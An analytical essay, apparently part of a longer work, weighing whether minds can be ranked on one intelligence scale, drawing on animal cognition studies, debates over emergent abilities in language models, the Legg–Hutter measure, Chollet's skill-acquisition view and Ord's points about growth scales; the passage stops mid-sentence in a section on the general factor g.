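Counting neurons can't show how they are connected. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) reject Charles Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. They argue that human brains must have acquired a new way of representing things. They accept that animals notice relations between things they perceive, but they think only people reason about relations between relations. For example, a small child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the two pairs look nothing alike.

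Some animals seem to pass a test of this ability. An animal that sees the pair AA has to choose BB over CD, and one that sees EF has to choose GH over JJ. Apes, baboons and even pigeons have succeeded at versions of the task. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could succeed by choosing the display with about as much variety as the one it was shown.

Joël Fagot and colleagues trained two baboons and two people on displays of 16 pictures that were either all alike or all different, then cut the number of pictures in the sample display to two. The people did about as well as before. The baboons still recognised "same" but fell to chance on "different". Entropy, one measure of variety, is log₂ n bits for n different pictures, so it drops from 4 bits for sixteen different pictures to 1 bit for two. For identical pictures it is always zero. An animal that responds to variety would therefore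 have trouble with the "different" trials, as the baboons did.

Penn and colleagues believe that people can separate a role from whoever fills it, so that "loves" means the same whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. They describe a computer model that adds a system for doing this on top of a simpler one. Because it was hard to get a neural network to do this at all, they think a larger brain alone is unlikely to have produced the ability.

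That inference looks weaker now. In 2023 Keith Holyoak himself, with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu, reported that GPT-3, a language model not designed to solve analogies, matched or beat people on most of their analogy tests. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found in 2024 that GPT models did much worse when the problems used a scrambled alphabet, while people still did well, so the models' ability may be shallower than it first seemed. Still, the trouble engineers had in 2008 is poor evidence about what growth can produce.

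Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, warns that Penn and colleagues may be dismissing animals' abilities too quickly, as many before them have done. Penn and colleagues themselves concede in a footnote that all biological differences are ultimately a matter of degree. The gap they describe is between living species, and it looks abrupt partly because the species in between have died out. They claim that human and animal minds work differently and that this difference evolved in small steps. That is compatible with gradual growth, even if the change involved more than an increase in size.

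### Toddlers and chimpanzees

If larger brains simply made people better at everything, people should outdo apes by about the same amount on every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but had no schooling. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as its container moved. Others were social, such as copying a solution or working out what someone was trying to do.

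| Average share correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children did as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks and twice as well on social ones. The tie on physical tasks is more striking because a child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's. Tomasello and Moll (2010) conclude that people can't differ from apes simply by having more "cerebral horsepower". Tomasello was also one of the researchers on the original study.

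But the children were far from fully developed, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Adult humans would presumably have outperformed the apes on both kinds of task. The results show that the human advantage appears first in social skills, which doesn't rule out a general advantage that takes longer to develop. The social learning score also came from only three trials, and the demonstrator was human, which may have favored the children. Herrmann and colleagues answer that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that using a human demonstrator made much difference.

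The averages also hide large differences within the causality tasks. Chimpanzees were far better at using a stick to get a reward (74% to 23%), while children were better at using a noise to work out where a reward was hidden (85% to 61%). Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that people may be special in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would bring their view close to that of Penn and colleagues.

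### What culture may have done

Herrmann and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which children's social skills let them learn what earlier generations worked out. In a passage that Penn and colleagues quote, Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy suggest that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would end up with cognitive skills not very different from an ape's. On this view, language and accumulated culture account for most of the difference between what apes and adult humans can do.

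The account is attractive because it needs only a small change in the brain. Suppose each generation passes on a fraction f of its techniques and invents new ones equal to a fraction r of what it knew. Each generation then has f + r times as many techniques as the last. If r is 5% and f is 94%, the stock shrinks by 1% per generation, and after a thousand generations almost nothing is left. If f is 96%, the stock grows by 1% per generation, and after a thousand generations it is about 21,000 times as large. Real cultures are more complicated, but the calculation shows how a slight improvement in copying could separate a species that accumulates knowledge from one that doesn't.

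Penn and colleagues doubt that language did so much. After decades of training, apes and other animals that had learned to use symbols were no better than untrained ones at reasoning about hidden causes or other minds. A man whose brain damage had left him unable to produce or understand sentences still looked after his family's finances and passed tests of causal reasoning. But he had used language for most of his life, and it could have shaped his brain in lasting ways. Deaf children who invent gestural languages with their own grammar are better evidence because they add structure that nobody taught them, though they too grow up among people.

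Others think the brain and culture worked together. Gentner and Christie (2008) describe a feedback cycle in which an inborn talent for understanding relations helps children learn language, and language then gives them words for more relations. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, accepts that animals can't handle such relations the way people do, but asks whether the symbols people have created cause the difference.

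Bostrom argues that better brains must account for much of the human advantage over apes, because members of isolated hunter-gatherer bands are far more capable than apes without belonging to any large society. But even a band of thirty people inherits snares, poisons and fire-making from thousands of earlier generations, and Bostrom acknowledges in a note that this makes the example hard to interpret. The desert island experiment would settle the matter, but nobody could ethically run it. Researchers have in effect run the reverse experiment by raising apes among people, and the results show that culture doesn't produce a human mind in every brain.

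If culture explains most of the gap in ability between apes and people, that gap is a poor guide to what a larger individual mind could do, but a better one to what happens when minds start to pass on knowledge more reliably. Neural networks can pass on what they have learned almost perfectly by being copied, so this explanation doesn't obviously support the view that machines will stay close to the human level.

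### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a long scale of intelligence to show how quickly a machine might overtake people. He argues that sexual reproduction keeps the brain design of all humans nearly the same. A complex organ depends on many genes, and a child gets a random half of each parent's. If some of the necessary genes were rare, children would rarely inherit all the genes the organ needs. Einstein therefore can't have had a major piece of mental machinery that the village idiot lacked, and the difference between them must come from small adjustments to a shared design. An AI that improves steadily might then spend decades below the village idiot's level and pass Einstein soon after reaching it.

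*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, notes that Bostrom adopts this picture. It also quotes an objection from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspects that growing complexity may limit how far intelligence can increase. Bengio thinks this could explain why whales and elephants, with larger brains than ours, aren't superintelligent. A simpler explanation is that those animals have fewer neurons in the cortex than people do. Elephants are therefore little evidence for such a limit, though it may still exist.

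Evolution seems to support Yudkowsky, because it took only a few million years to get from an ape to a species that could land on the Moon, after hundreds of millions of years of animals that never came close. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that evolution was not selecting for technological ability, since chimpanzees that were slightly better at science would have gained almost nothing from it. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at technology could therefore go unused for a very long time, and when some of them finally became useful for survival, progress looked sudden. But AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they should find such easy improvements earlier and see smoother progress.

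Chess fits Christiano's account. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack won a tournament game against a human amateur, but no program beat a world champion in a match until Deep Blue did in 1997. Progressing from amateur to champion level took thirty years of deliberate effort, even though the two human players had brains of the same design. Christiano's reply is weaker for abilities that developers don't measure or reward. A model trained to predict text may be as far from its best at some other task as chimpanzees were from their best at engineering, and a small change in training could then produce a large gain.

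### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Language models offer a more direct test, because researchers can train the same design at many sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Arithmetic was a common example. OpenAI reported in 2020 that its largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, solved 80% of three-digit additions, while a version with 13 billion weights solved fewer than 10%.

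In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. An answer to a sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake spoils the answer. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is

pⁿ

Steady improvement in p then produces a sudden rise in the final score:

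| Accuracy per step | Ten steps, all correct | A hundred steps, all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 1 in 5 billion |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

Someone who looked only at the ten-step scores might think the model had suddenly learned a skill between the first and second rows. On a hundred-step task, the same model would seem to have learned nothing until the third row.

A pass mark can also make gradual growth look like a sudden jump. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an underlying score grows smoothly with the logarithm of a model's size, but the test records only whether the score is above a threshold. The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 at one size, though nothing special happens to the model there.

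Schaeffer and colleagues reported that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required the answer to match exactly. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps in scores mostly became smooth curves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps could be real and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models.

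### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Some jumps in ability remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their training loss, which measures how badly they predict text, instead of by their size. It scores multiple-choice exams in three ways, including the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. With four options, a model that gives each of them 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and a perfect model scores zero. Even small changes in the probabilities affect this score, so it has no cutoff that could create a jump. All three measures still began to improve only after the loss had fallen below a certain level.

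Chance in training may explain other jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small models that differ only in their random starting points. On sums longer than those in training, the models fell into two groups, one much better than the other, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous score based on the worst error in each answer. If greater size only raises a model's chance of landing in the better group, the average over many runs at each size will rise smoothly, while results from one run at each size will seem to jump. Companies usually train their largest model only once, so they would see the jump.

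*Evidence of Phase Transitions* also reports abrupt changes, this time in several continuous measures of small models' output, including word length and vocabulary. These measures changed together, which would be unlikely if scoring were the whole explanation. But a sudden change in which words a tiny model produces is very different from a new ability to reason.

Other researchers accept that larger models can do more but deny that they have gained a new ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Sheng Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed new abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). This suggests that the models have no separate faculty of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the combination can do nothing new, because a combination can do things that its parts can't do separately.

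The debate is also no longer only about model size. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) covers models trained with rewards to reason at length before answering, and describes them as shifting from following procedures to planning strategy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives multi-step reasoning as an example of an emergent ability, but describes its suddenness as contested. The scoring critique seems right about many of the original examples, but not all of them.

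### When a smooth change matters in practice

A jump in measured ability can matter even when the scoring method creates it. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in a ten-digit account number doesn't reach the right person. For many jobs, the customer cares only about all-or-nothing scoring, even though it is often criticised as crude. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* similarly argues that the choice of measure also has to reflect whether a model has mastered the task.

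Whether higher accuracy lets a model do new tasks depends on whether a weaker model could succeed by retrying. At 80% accuracy per step, the model in the example completes a ten-step task 11% of the time. If a computer can check the answers and failures do no harm, twenty attempts give it about a 90% chance of at least one success, as good as a single attempt at 99% accuracy per step. The better model is then only more convenient. It has a real advantage if nobody can check the answer or if the first failure does lasting damage, as in surgery. On a hundred-step task, the weaker model would need billions of attempts, so the better model can do something that the weaker one in practice can't.

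Another way to measure the improvement is by the length of task that a model completes half the time. That length is about 3 steps at 80% accuracy per step, 13 at 95% and 69 at 99%, so the last few percentage points add the most steps. A model can gain those points by checking its own work. If it is right 95% of the time and learns to catch and correct four out of five of its mistakes, its accuracy rises to 99%. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, and a model that repeats the same misunderstanding at every step won't improve in this way.

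These are all changes in what the model can do, and it could be working exactly as before but making fewer mistakes. A small network trained on clock arithmetic shows that gradual growth can also change how a model works. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported on this network, which added numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It saw 30% of the possible sums during training and at first memorised them, so it failed on the rest. Much later in training, its score on the unseen sums rose sharply. The researchers examined the weights and found that a general method of addition had been forming gradually before the score rose, and that the network then dropped the memorised answers.

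No amount of memorising the training sums would have given the network the answer to an unseen one, so the two methods differ in kind if the test is whether more of the same capacity would close the gap. Yet the network got from one to the other through many tiny changes to its weights. Something similar could be true of apes and people. A baboon that became better at judging variety would still not understand what a grandmother is, but a lineage whose brains grew slowly might have arrived at a method for understanding it.

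## Ranking minds that have many abilities

A mind that gains a new ability may not improve at anything else, and may even get worse at some things, so it can be hard to say whether it has become more intelligent overall. Critics of the one-scale view think such questions often have no answer. Some conclude that "smarter than people" is meaningless, which is a much stronger claim than their arguments support.

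### The case against a single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made the best-known version of this case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, and says no scientific evidence supports any such order. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence with the old ladder of evolution, on which fish lead up to mammals and mammals to people. Biologists now draw evolution as a branching tree, and every living species has been evolving for equally long.

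Kelly also argues that no mind can be best at everything, because engineers always have to trade one quality against another. Machines as a group beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expects AI to develop the same way, into hundreds of kinds of thinking that are mostly unlike ours. He compares this to flight, where a propeller and a fixed wing are unlike a bird's flapping wings. He admits he could be wrong and that someone may yet discover a universal measure of intelligence.

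Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain why such a measure would be hard to find. Researchers might list every type of cognitive task, give each type a weight, and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Others could use a different list and weights that are about as plausible and get a very different number. Using people as the standard doesn't help much, because it favours whatever our species happens to do well. People learn languages easily but reason badly about abstract logic, and almost all their plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

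Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours, and they expect AI to be "strange". A mind can be familiar outwardly, by acting as we do on intellectual tasks, or inwardly, by using the same mechanisms. A chatbot that passes for a person is outwardly familiar in conversation, whatever happens inside it. A strange intelligence combines superhuman skills with mistakes that few people would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a mistake shows only that the system has a blind spot, as people do when an optical illusion fools them. Someone who ranks all minds on one scale might instead take it as proof that the system is far below us.

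Someone who holds the one-scale view can accept much of this, because a machine could match people overall with a very different mix of strengths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbers who take different paths up a mountain but must all pass the three-quarter mark to reach the summit. They reply that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. They also doubt that machines will outdo people at virtually everything, and expect people to keep some advantages as long as humans and machines have different architectures.

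In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane objects to the concept of intelligence itself. Crane argues that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". People can think intelligently or unintelligently, so intelligence is not an ingredient of thought that scientists could isolate and build into a computer. Someone who is poor at mathematics may have a sharp sense of what other people feel, and whether we call that intelligent depends on the context. Crane concludes that there is no scale with the philosopher David Chalmers at the top and a bacterium at the bottom, and therefore no such thing as Bostrom's superintelligence.

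The last step doesn't follow. "Good cook" is also an evaluative phrase, and good cooking has no hidden nature, but a cook who makes every dish better than another cook does is still the better cook. Bostrom's definition is about performance in particular domains, and Crane accepts that there are facts about people's cognitive capacities. His argument is a stronger objection to the hope of finding one general ingredient of intelligence that engineers could increase.

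### Three minds and three skills

A small example shows how far the critics are right. The table gives three minds' scores out of ten on three skills, averaged in two ways.

| | Mathematics | Social skill | Manual skill | Equal weights | Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| System | 9 | 6 | 2 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Third mind | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9.3 | 9.7 |

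The person ranks above the system when the weights are equal, but below it when most of the weight is on mathematics. If we keep the weight on social skill at 0.2, the order changes when mathematics gets more than half of the total. No fact about the two minds determines which weights are correct. A software company and a nursing home would choose different weights, and each could be right for its own purposes.

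The rule for combining scores matters as well as the weights. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares AI models under a range of rules that depend on an exponent p. The usual formula for such averages is

M_p = [(x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x_n^p) / n]^(1/p)

where x₁ to x_n are the scores. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p penalise weak spots more heavily. A system that scored 10, 10 and 1 would beat the person by 7.0 to 6.7 on the ordinary average. With p at −1, it would lose by 2.5 to 6.4.

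Weak spots are penalised because a severe deficit in one faculty usually impairs a person as a whole. This is less clear for machines, since a system with no manual skill can ask a person or a robot to do manual work. So the choice of rule, like the choice of weights, depends partly on how people will use the system.

The third mind is ahead on every skill, so none of these choices changes its rank. It comes first under any positive weights and any value of p, because raising a score never lowers the average. Being ahead on every skill is called dominance, and the standard reply to Kelly is based on it.

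Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that "smarter than humans" can be meaningful even if intelligence has many dimensions. He gives the example of playing center field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major league center fielder is far better at the job than Felten because each is far better at every one of those skills. He expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another, with no single moment when they become more intelligent.

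A reader of Felten's post objected that we know what skills center field requires but have no such list for intelligence. The objection is fair, because whether one mind dominates another depends on which abilities are listed. If we split mathematics into algebra, geometry and twenty other subjects, the third mind may be worse than the person at one of them. A longer list makes dominance harder to achieve, but not meaningless.

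Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also accept Kelly's premise. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that intelligence is not a single quantity that researchers can simply produce more of, and that progress can run into bottlenecks. But they point out that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and people still far surpass chimpanzees. They think a similar gap could open between machines and people.

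### Being better at nearly everything

A mind can be very likely to beat people at each ability and still be very unlikely to beat them at all of them. Consider a list of fifty abilities on which a future system has a 90% chance of exceeding people at each one. If the chances are independent, the chance that it exceeds people at all fifty is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. Even with a 99% chance on each ability, the chance of a clean sweep is only about 61%. Anyone who infers that a system will dominate people because it will probably beat them at any ability one cares to name is making a mistake about probability.

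This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the same improvement in a system tends to raise many abilities together, the chance of exceeding people on all fifty is higher. In the extreme case where the system exceeds people either at everything or at nothing, that chance is 90%. Finding out how closely abilities go together requires test data. The probabilities can also change, because developers can work on whatever a system does badly.

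Superintelligence also requires less than dominance, because Bostrom's definition covers only *virtually* all domains. If that means at least 45 of the fifty abilities, the chance rises from 0.5% to about 62%, and if 40 are enough, it is 99%. The result therefore depends heavily on how "virtually", a vague word, is interpreted. It also matters which abilities are missing, because a system worse than people only at recognising smells would be very different from one worse only at noticing its own mistakes.

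A mind that doesn't dominate another can still rank above it under almost any reasonable weighting. If the third mind's manual skill were 7 instead of 9, the person would be better at that one skill, but would rank higher overall only if manual skill had more than two-thirds of the total weight, and sometimes not even then. If we count every possible set of weights equally, the third mind ranks above the person under about 94% of them, while the original system does so under only 32%. Counting them equally is a choice, but the difference between 94% and 32% shows that some comparisons are much less arbitrary than others.

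People rank above squirrels in this looser sense. We don't dominate them, because they are better at remembering where they buried acorns, but we would have to give that ability an absurd amount of weight to rank squirrels first. Similarly, people don't have to beat chimpanzees at every task to be far more capable overall. The chimpanzee comparison therefore supports a weaker claim than Felten's center fielder does, but one that is closer to what a superintelligence would need. Kelly's eight animals are hard to rank because each has its own strengths, but that doesn't show that two minds are hard to rank when one is better at almost everything.

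### Whether every strength has a cost

Dominance might be impossible if every gain in one ability required a loss in another. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, argues for something like this in an essay first published in 2017 on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective. He starts from the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. They proved that a method that does better than average on one class of problems must do correspondingly worse on the rest, so all methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

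For example, a forecaster might see two days of weather and have to predict the third. If each day is either sunny or rainy, there are eight possible three-day sequences. Each pair of opening days is followed by sun in one sequence and rain in another, so any rule, whether "the same as yesterday" or "the opposite of yesterday", is right for exactly four of the eight.

The tie depends on counting all eight sequences equally, which assumes that past weather doesn't help predict future weather. In a town where the weather stays the same from day to day 70% of the time, the forecast "the same as yesterday" is right 70% of the time and the opposite forecast 30%. Real environments have regularities, so they are not a uniform sample of all possible environments. A mind that exploits these regularities can do better than another at a huge range of real tasks, though it does worse in chaotic worlds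 that nobody will ever live in.

Hoel concedes that the theorems ignore how likely different problems are. He relies instead on a broader principle, which he illustrates with an analogy from biology. We can define a "superorganism" that is fitter than every existing species in that species' own environment. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, multiply faster than ordinary bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. No such organism could exist, and Hoel thinks the same is true of a mind that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker, tells funny stories, factors enormous numbers and plans world domination.

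This is a good argument against a mind that is best at everything, but a superintelligence only needs to beat people, not every possible specialist. A modern family car is faster, safer and more economical than a car from 1920, although its designers still have to trade speed against fuel. Such trade-offs limit the best design at a given level of technology, but a better technology can still improve everything at once. A reader commenting on Hoel's essay makes a similar point about people and lizards, and adds that human abilities may be far from the limit where improving one means weakening another.

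Software may also be able to avoid some trade-offs that animals face. An orca can't borrow a bacterium's metabolism, but a general AI system can run a chess program when it needs to play chess. It then plays about as well as the specialist, though it has to choose the right program. A person competing against the combination will lose whether we count it as one mind or several. This doesn't work for tasks that require several skills to work closely together.

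Hoel cited Julian Togelius's research on AI that plays computer games, in which no simple program did well across a full set of games. In a later note to the essay, Hoel accepts that single systems can now do well at many tasks and expects human-level general AI in his lifetime. He still thinks a true superintelligence is impossible. His change of mind is reasonable, but it removes much of the practical evidence for the principle, because generality has turned out to be easier to achieve than the principle implied.

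### The Legg–Hutter measure

If environments shouldn't all count equally, the obvious question is how to weight them. Legg and Hutter's formula, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), gives one answer:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate.

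One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess. Almost any task can be set up as an environment like this, because the designer decides what earns a reward.

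The value V depends on how early rewards are weighed against later ones. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round. A second agent spends 80 rounds exploring, earns 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the first has 90 points and the second has only 36, but the second overtakes it after 640 rounds. They avoid choosing a time limit by considering only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how much early rewards are worth compared with later ones.

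Legg and Hutter can't give every environment the same weight in their measure of intelligence, because there are infinitely many. They give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, which recommends the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but the designers of intelligence tests would mark that answer wrong.

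Researchers can only approximate the measure, because finding K would mean ruling out every shorter program that might produce the environment, and no general method can tell which of those programs run forever. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) approximated it by running agents on randomly generated programs, and the agents that the researchers expected to be more intelligent scored higher.

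A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs it. The table shows how the choice of machine can reverse a ranking in a world with only three environments.

| Environment | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Length on machine 1 | Length on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3 bits | 6 bits |
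| Y | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5 bits | 3 bits |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.9 | 6 bits | 5 bits |

On machine 1, environment X has a weight of 1/8, and agent A wins by 0.120 to 0.105. On machine 2, X has a weight of 1/64, and agent B wins by 0.148 to 0.042. The agents behave identically in both cases. Choosing a reference machine is therefore another way to choose weights, though a much less obvious one.

This choice changes K by no more than a constant, because one machine can imitate another with a translation program of fixed length. Computer scientists often treat the choice as harmless for that reason, but K is in the exponent here, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

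*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible Legg–Hutter score on its own reference machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a different one. Any computable way of behaving, however foolish, can score close to the maximum on some machine. For example, the simplest environment by far on a machine might be one that rewards an agent for always pressing the left button and gives it nothing ever again if it presses anything else. Pressing left forever would then be nearly perfect behaviour, and an agent that explores would score very badly. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is entirely subjective.

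These machines are deliberately perverse, and natural ones may cause much less trouble. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* reports that its results stayed broadly the same after various small changes to its reference machine. But it tested variants of only one machine, and nobody has precisely defined a "natural" one.

Even a natural machine gives most of the weight to very simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a K above 100, yet those at or below 100 almost completely determine an agent's score. A hospital ward or a court would presumably take far more than 100 bits to describe, so the tasks people care about most would barely count. Genewein and colleagues suggest restricting the measure to tasks of present and future human interest, or giving such tasks more weight. That would make the measure more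 relevant but bring back the human-centred standard that Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticise.

Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI does not collect the highest reward in every environment, although no agent has a higher weighted average. AIXI is therefore the most intelligent agent possible on this scale, yet a specialist can beat it in the specialist's own environment. This agrees with Kelly that no mind is best at everything, but it also shows that such a mind can still come first on a precisely defined scale.

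### Skill and the speed of learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that measures of performance miss what matters about intelligence. In a 2019 paper, he argued that a system can be highly skilled at a task only because its makers gave it a great deal of knowledge or practice. He proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes this as measuring capability per unit of input rather than capability alone.

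For example, a system might win 90% of its games at an unfamiliar board game after 10,000 practice games, while a person wins 70% after ten. The system is the better player, but the person gained far more from each game. On Chollet's view, the person has shown more intelligence. The Legg–Hutter measure also penalises slow learners, because an agent loses rewards it could have earned while learning. Unlike Chollet's measure, though, it doesn't penalise an agent for having the right answers built in. Chollet's formula roughly divides how far a task goes beyond what the learner already knows by the sum of the learner's built-in knowledge and experience.

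It is hard to decide what counts as input. A language model can learn a new task from three examples in a prompt, which looks efficient until we also count the trillions of tokens in its training data. A person's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and there is no agreed way to convert that into practice games. Ord lists training data, built-in information and computing power as possible inputs, and a system could use little of one and a lot of another.

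The answer also depends on whether we are measuring a learner or what it has learned. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI should be compared with a language model's design and training method together, rather than with a finished model whose weights are fixed. The question hardly comes up for people, because the person who learns is also the one who has the resulting abilities.

Chollet's measure improves on tests that reward memorised answers, but it doesn't provide a single natural scale. It is still an average over many tasks, which someone has to choose and weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that accumulated knowledge and flexible reasoning are so different that there is no neutral way to weigh one against the other. An employer who needs a surgeon tomorrow will care about existing skill, while one hiring for an unpredictable job will care more about the ability to learn.

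### Exponential and linear growth in the same system

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all minds, they would still have to decide what number to give each one. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, illustrates the problem with chess. Elo ratings come from a model in which each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. A player's rating is the logarithm of their strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

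The table follows a program that gains 100 points a year and plays against an opponent who never improves. It ignores draws.

| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the program's rating rises linearly, its odds grow exponentially, and its chance of winning hardly changes after the first few years. Ord notes that researchers have contrasted the linear progress of chess programs with faster progress in other fields, though they could equally have called the chess progress exponential.

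Overall measures of AI have the same problem, and it affects both sides of the debate. Kelly wrote that there was no evidence AI was becoming exponentially more intelligent, and that the experts he asked agreed they had no metric for intelligence. But without a metric, he couldn't show that progress was slower than exponential either.

If a measure A grows exponentially, at a rate kA, then log A grows at the constant rate kA/A = k. We learn little from a forecast that "intelligence will double every year" until we know whether it refers to A or log A.

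Some conclusions don't depend on the choice between A and log A. Ord asks whether, in a mathematical model, AI that improves AI could make a measure of ability reach infinity by a finite date. A grows without limit by that date if and only if log A does. Ord calls two measures related in this way "similar".

The question can have a different answer on a scale with a maximum. A system that completes 90% of its tasks fails once in every ten tasks on average, one that completes 99% fails once in a hundred, and one that completes 99.9% fails once in a thousand. If reliability reaches 100%, the average time between failures becomes infinite, although the system has only stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

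Ord thinks this applies to a widely used measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which an AI system fails half the time. According to Ord, even an infinite result would mean only that the system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test. It might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas.

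A change of scale can even reverse the ranking of two minds when we average their scores. In the example of the three minds, the person beat the system when all skills had equal weight. If we measure mathematics on a scale that doubles with every point, the person's 5 becomes 32 and the system's 9 becomes 512. The system now has the higher average, 173 to the person's 16, although neither has become better at mathematics. The third mind, whose 10 becomes 1,024, still beats both, because dominance depends only on which mind is ahead at each skill, not by how much.

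## What test scores show about a general factor and uneven abilities

Minds are easier to rank when those that are good at one task are also good at others, because a single number can then summarize their abilities. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren's marks in different subjects tended to rise and fall together, and he proposed that a single quantity, which he called g, explained the pattern. Researchers now calculate a similar quantity for AI models and often get a higher figure than for people. This doesn't show that models have a general ability like ours, because they can improve on many tests at once without one.

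### How to extract a general factor

Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation (picturing an object turned round). For each test, a researcher subtracts the average from every score and divides the result by the test's standard deviation. Each test then has a variance of 1, so the total variance to explain is 3. Suppose also that each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, where 1 would mean that the two scores rise together in exact proportion and 0 that they are unrelated.

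The researcher now looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person. The squared weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always win. Here the best weights are equal, 1/√3 each, and the variance of the sum is

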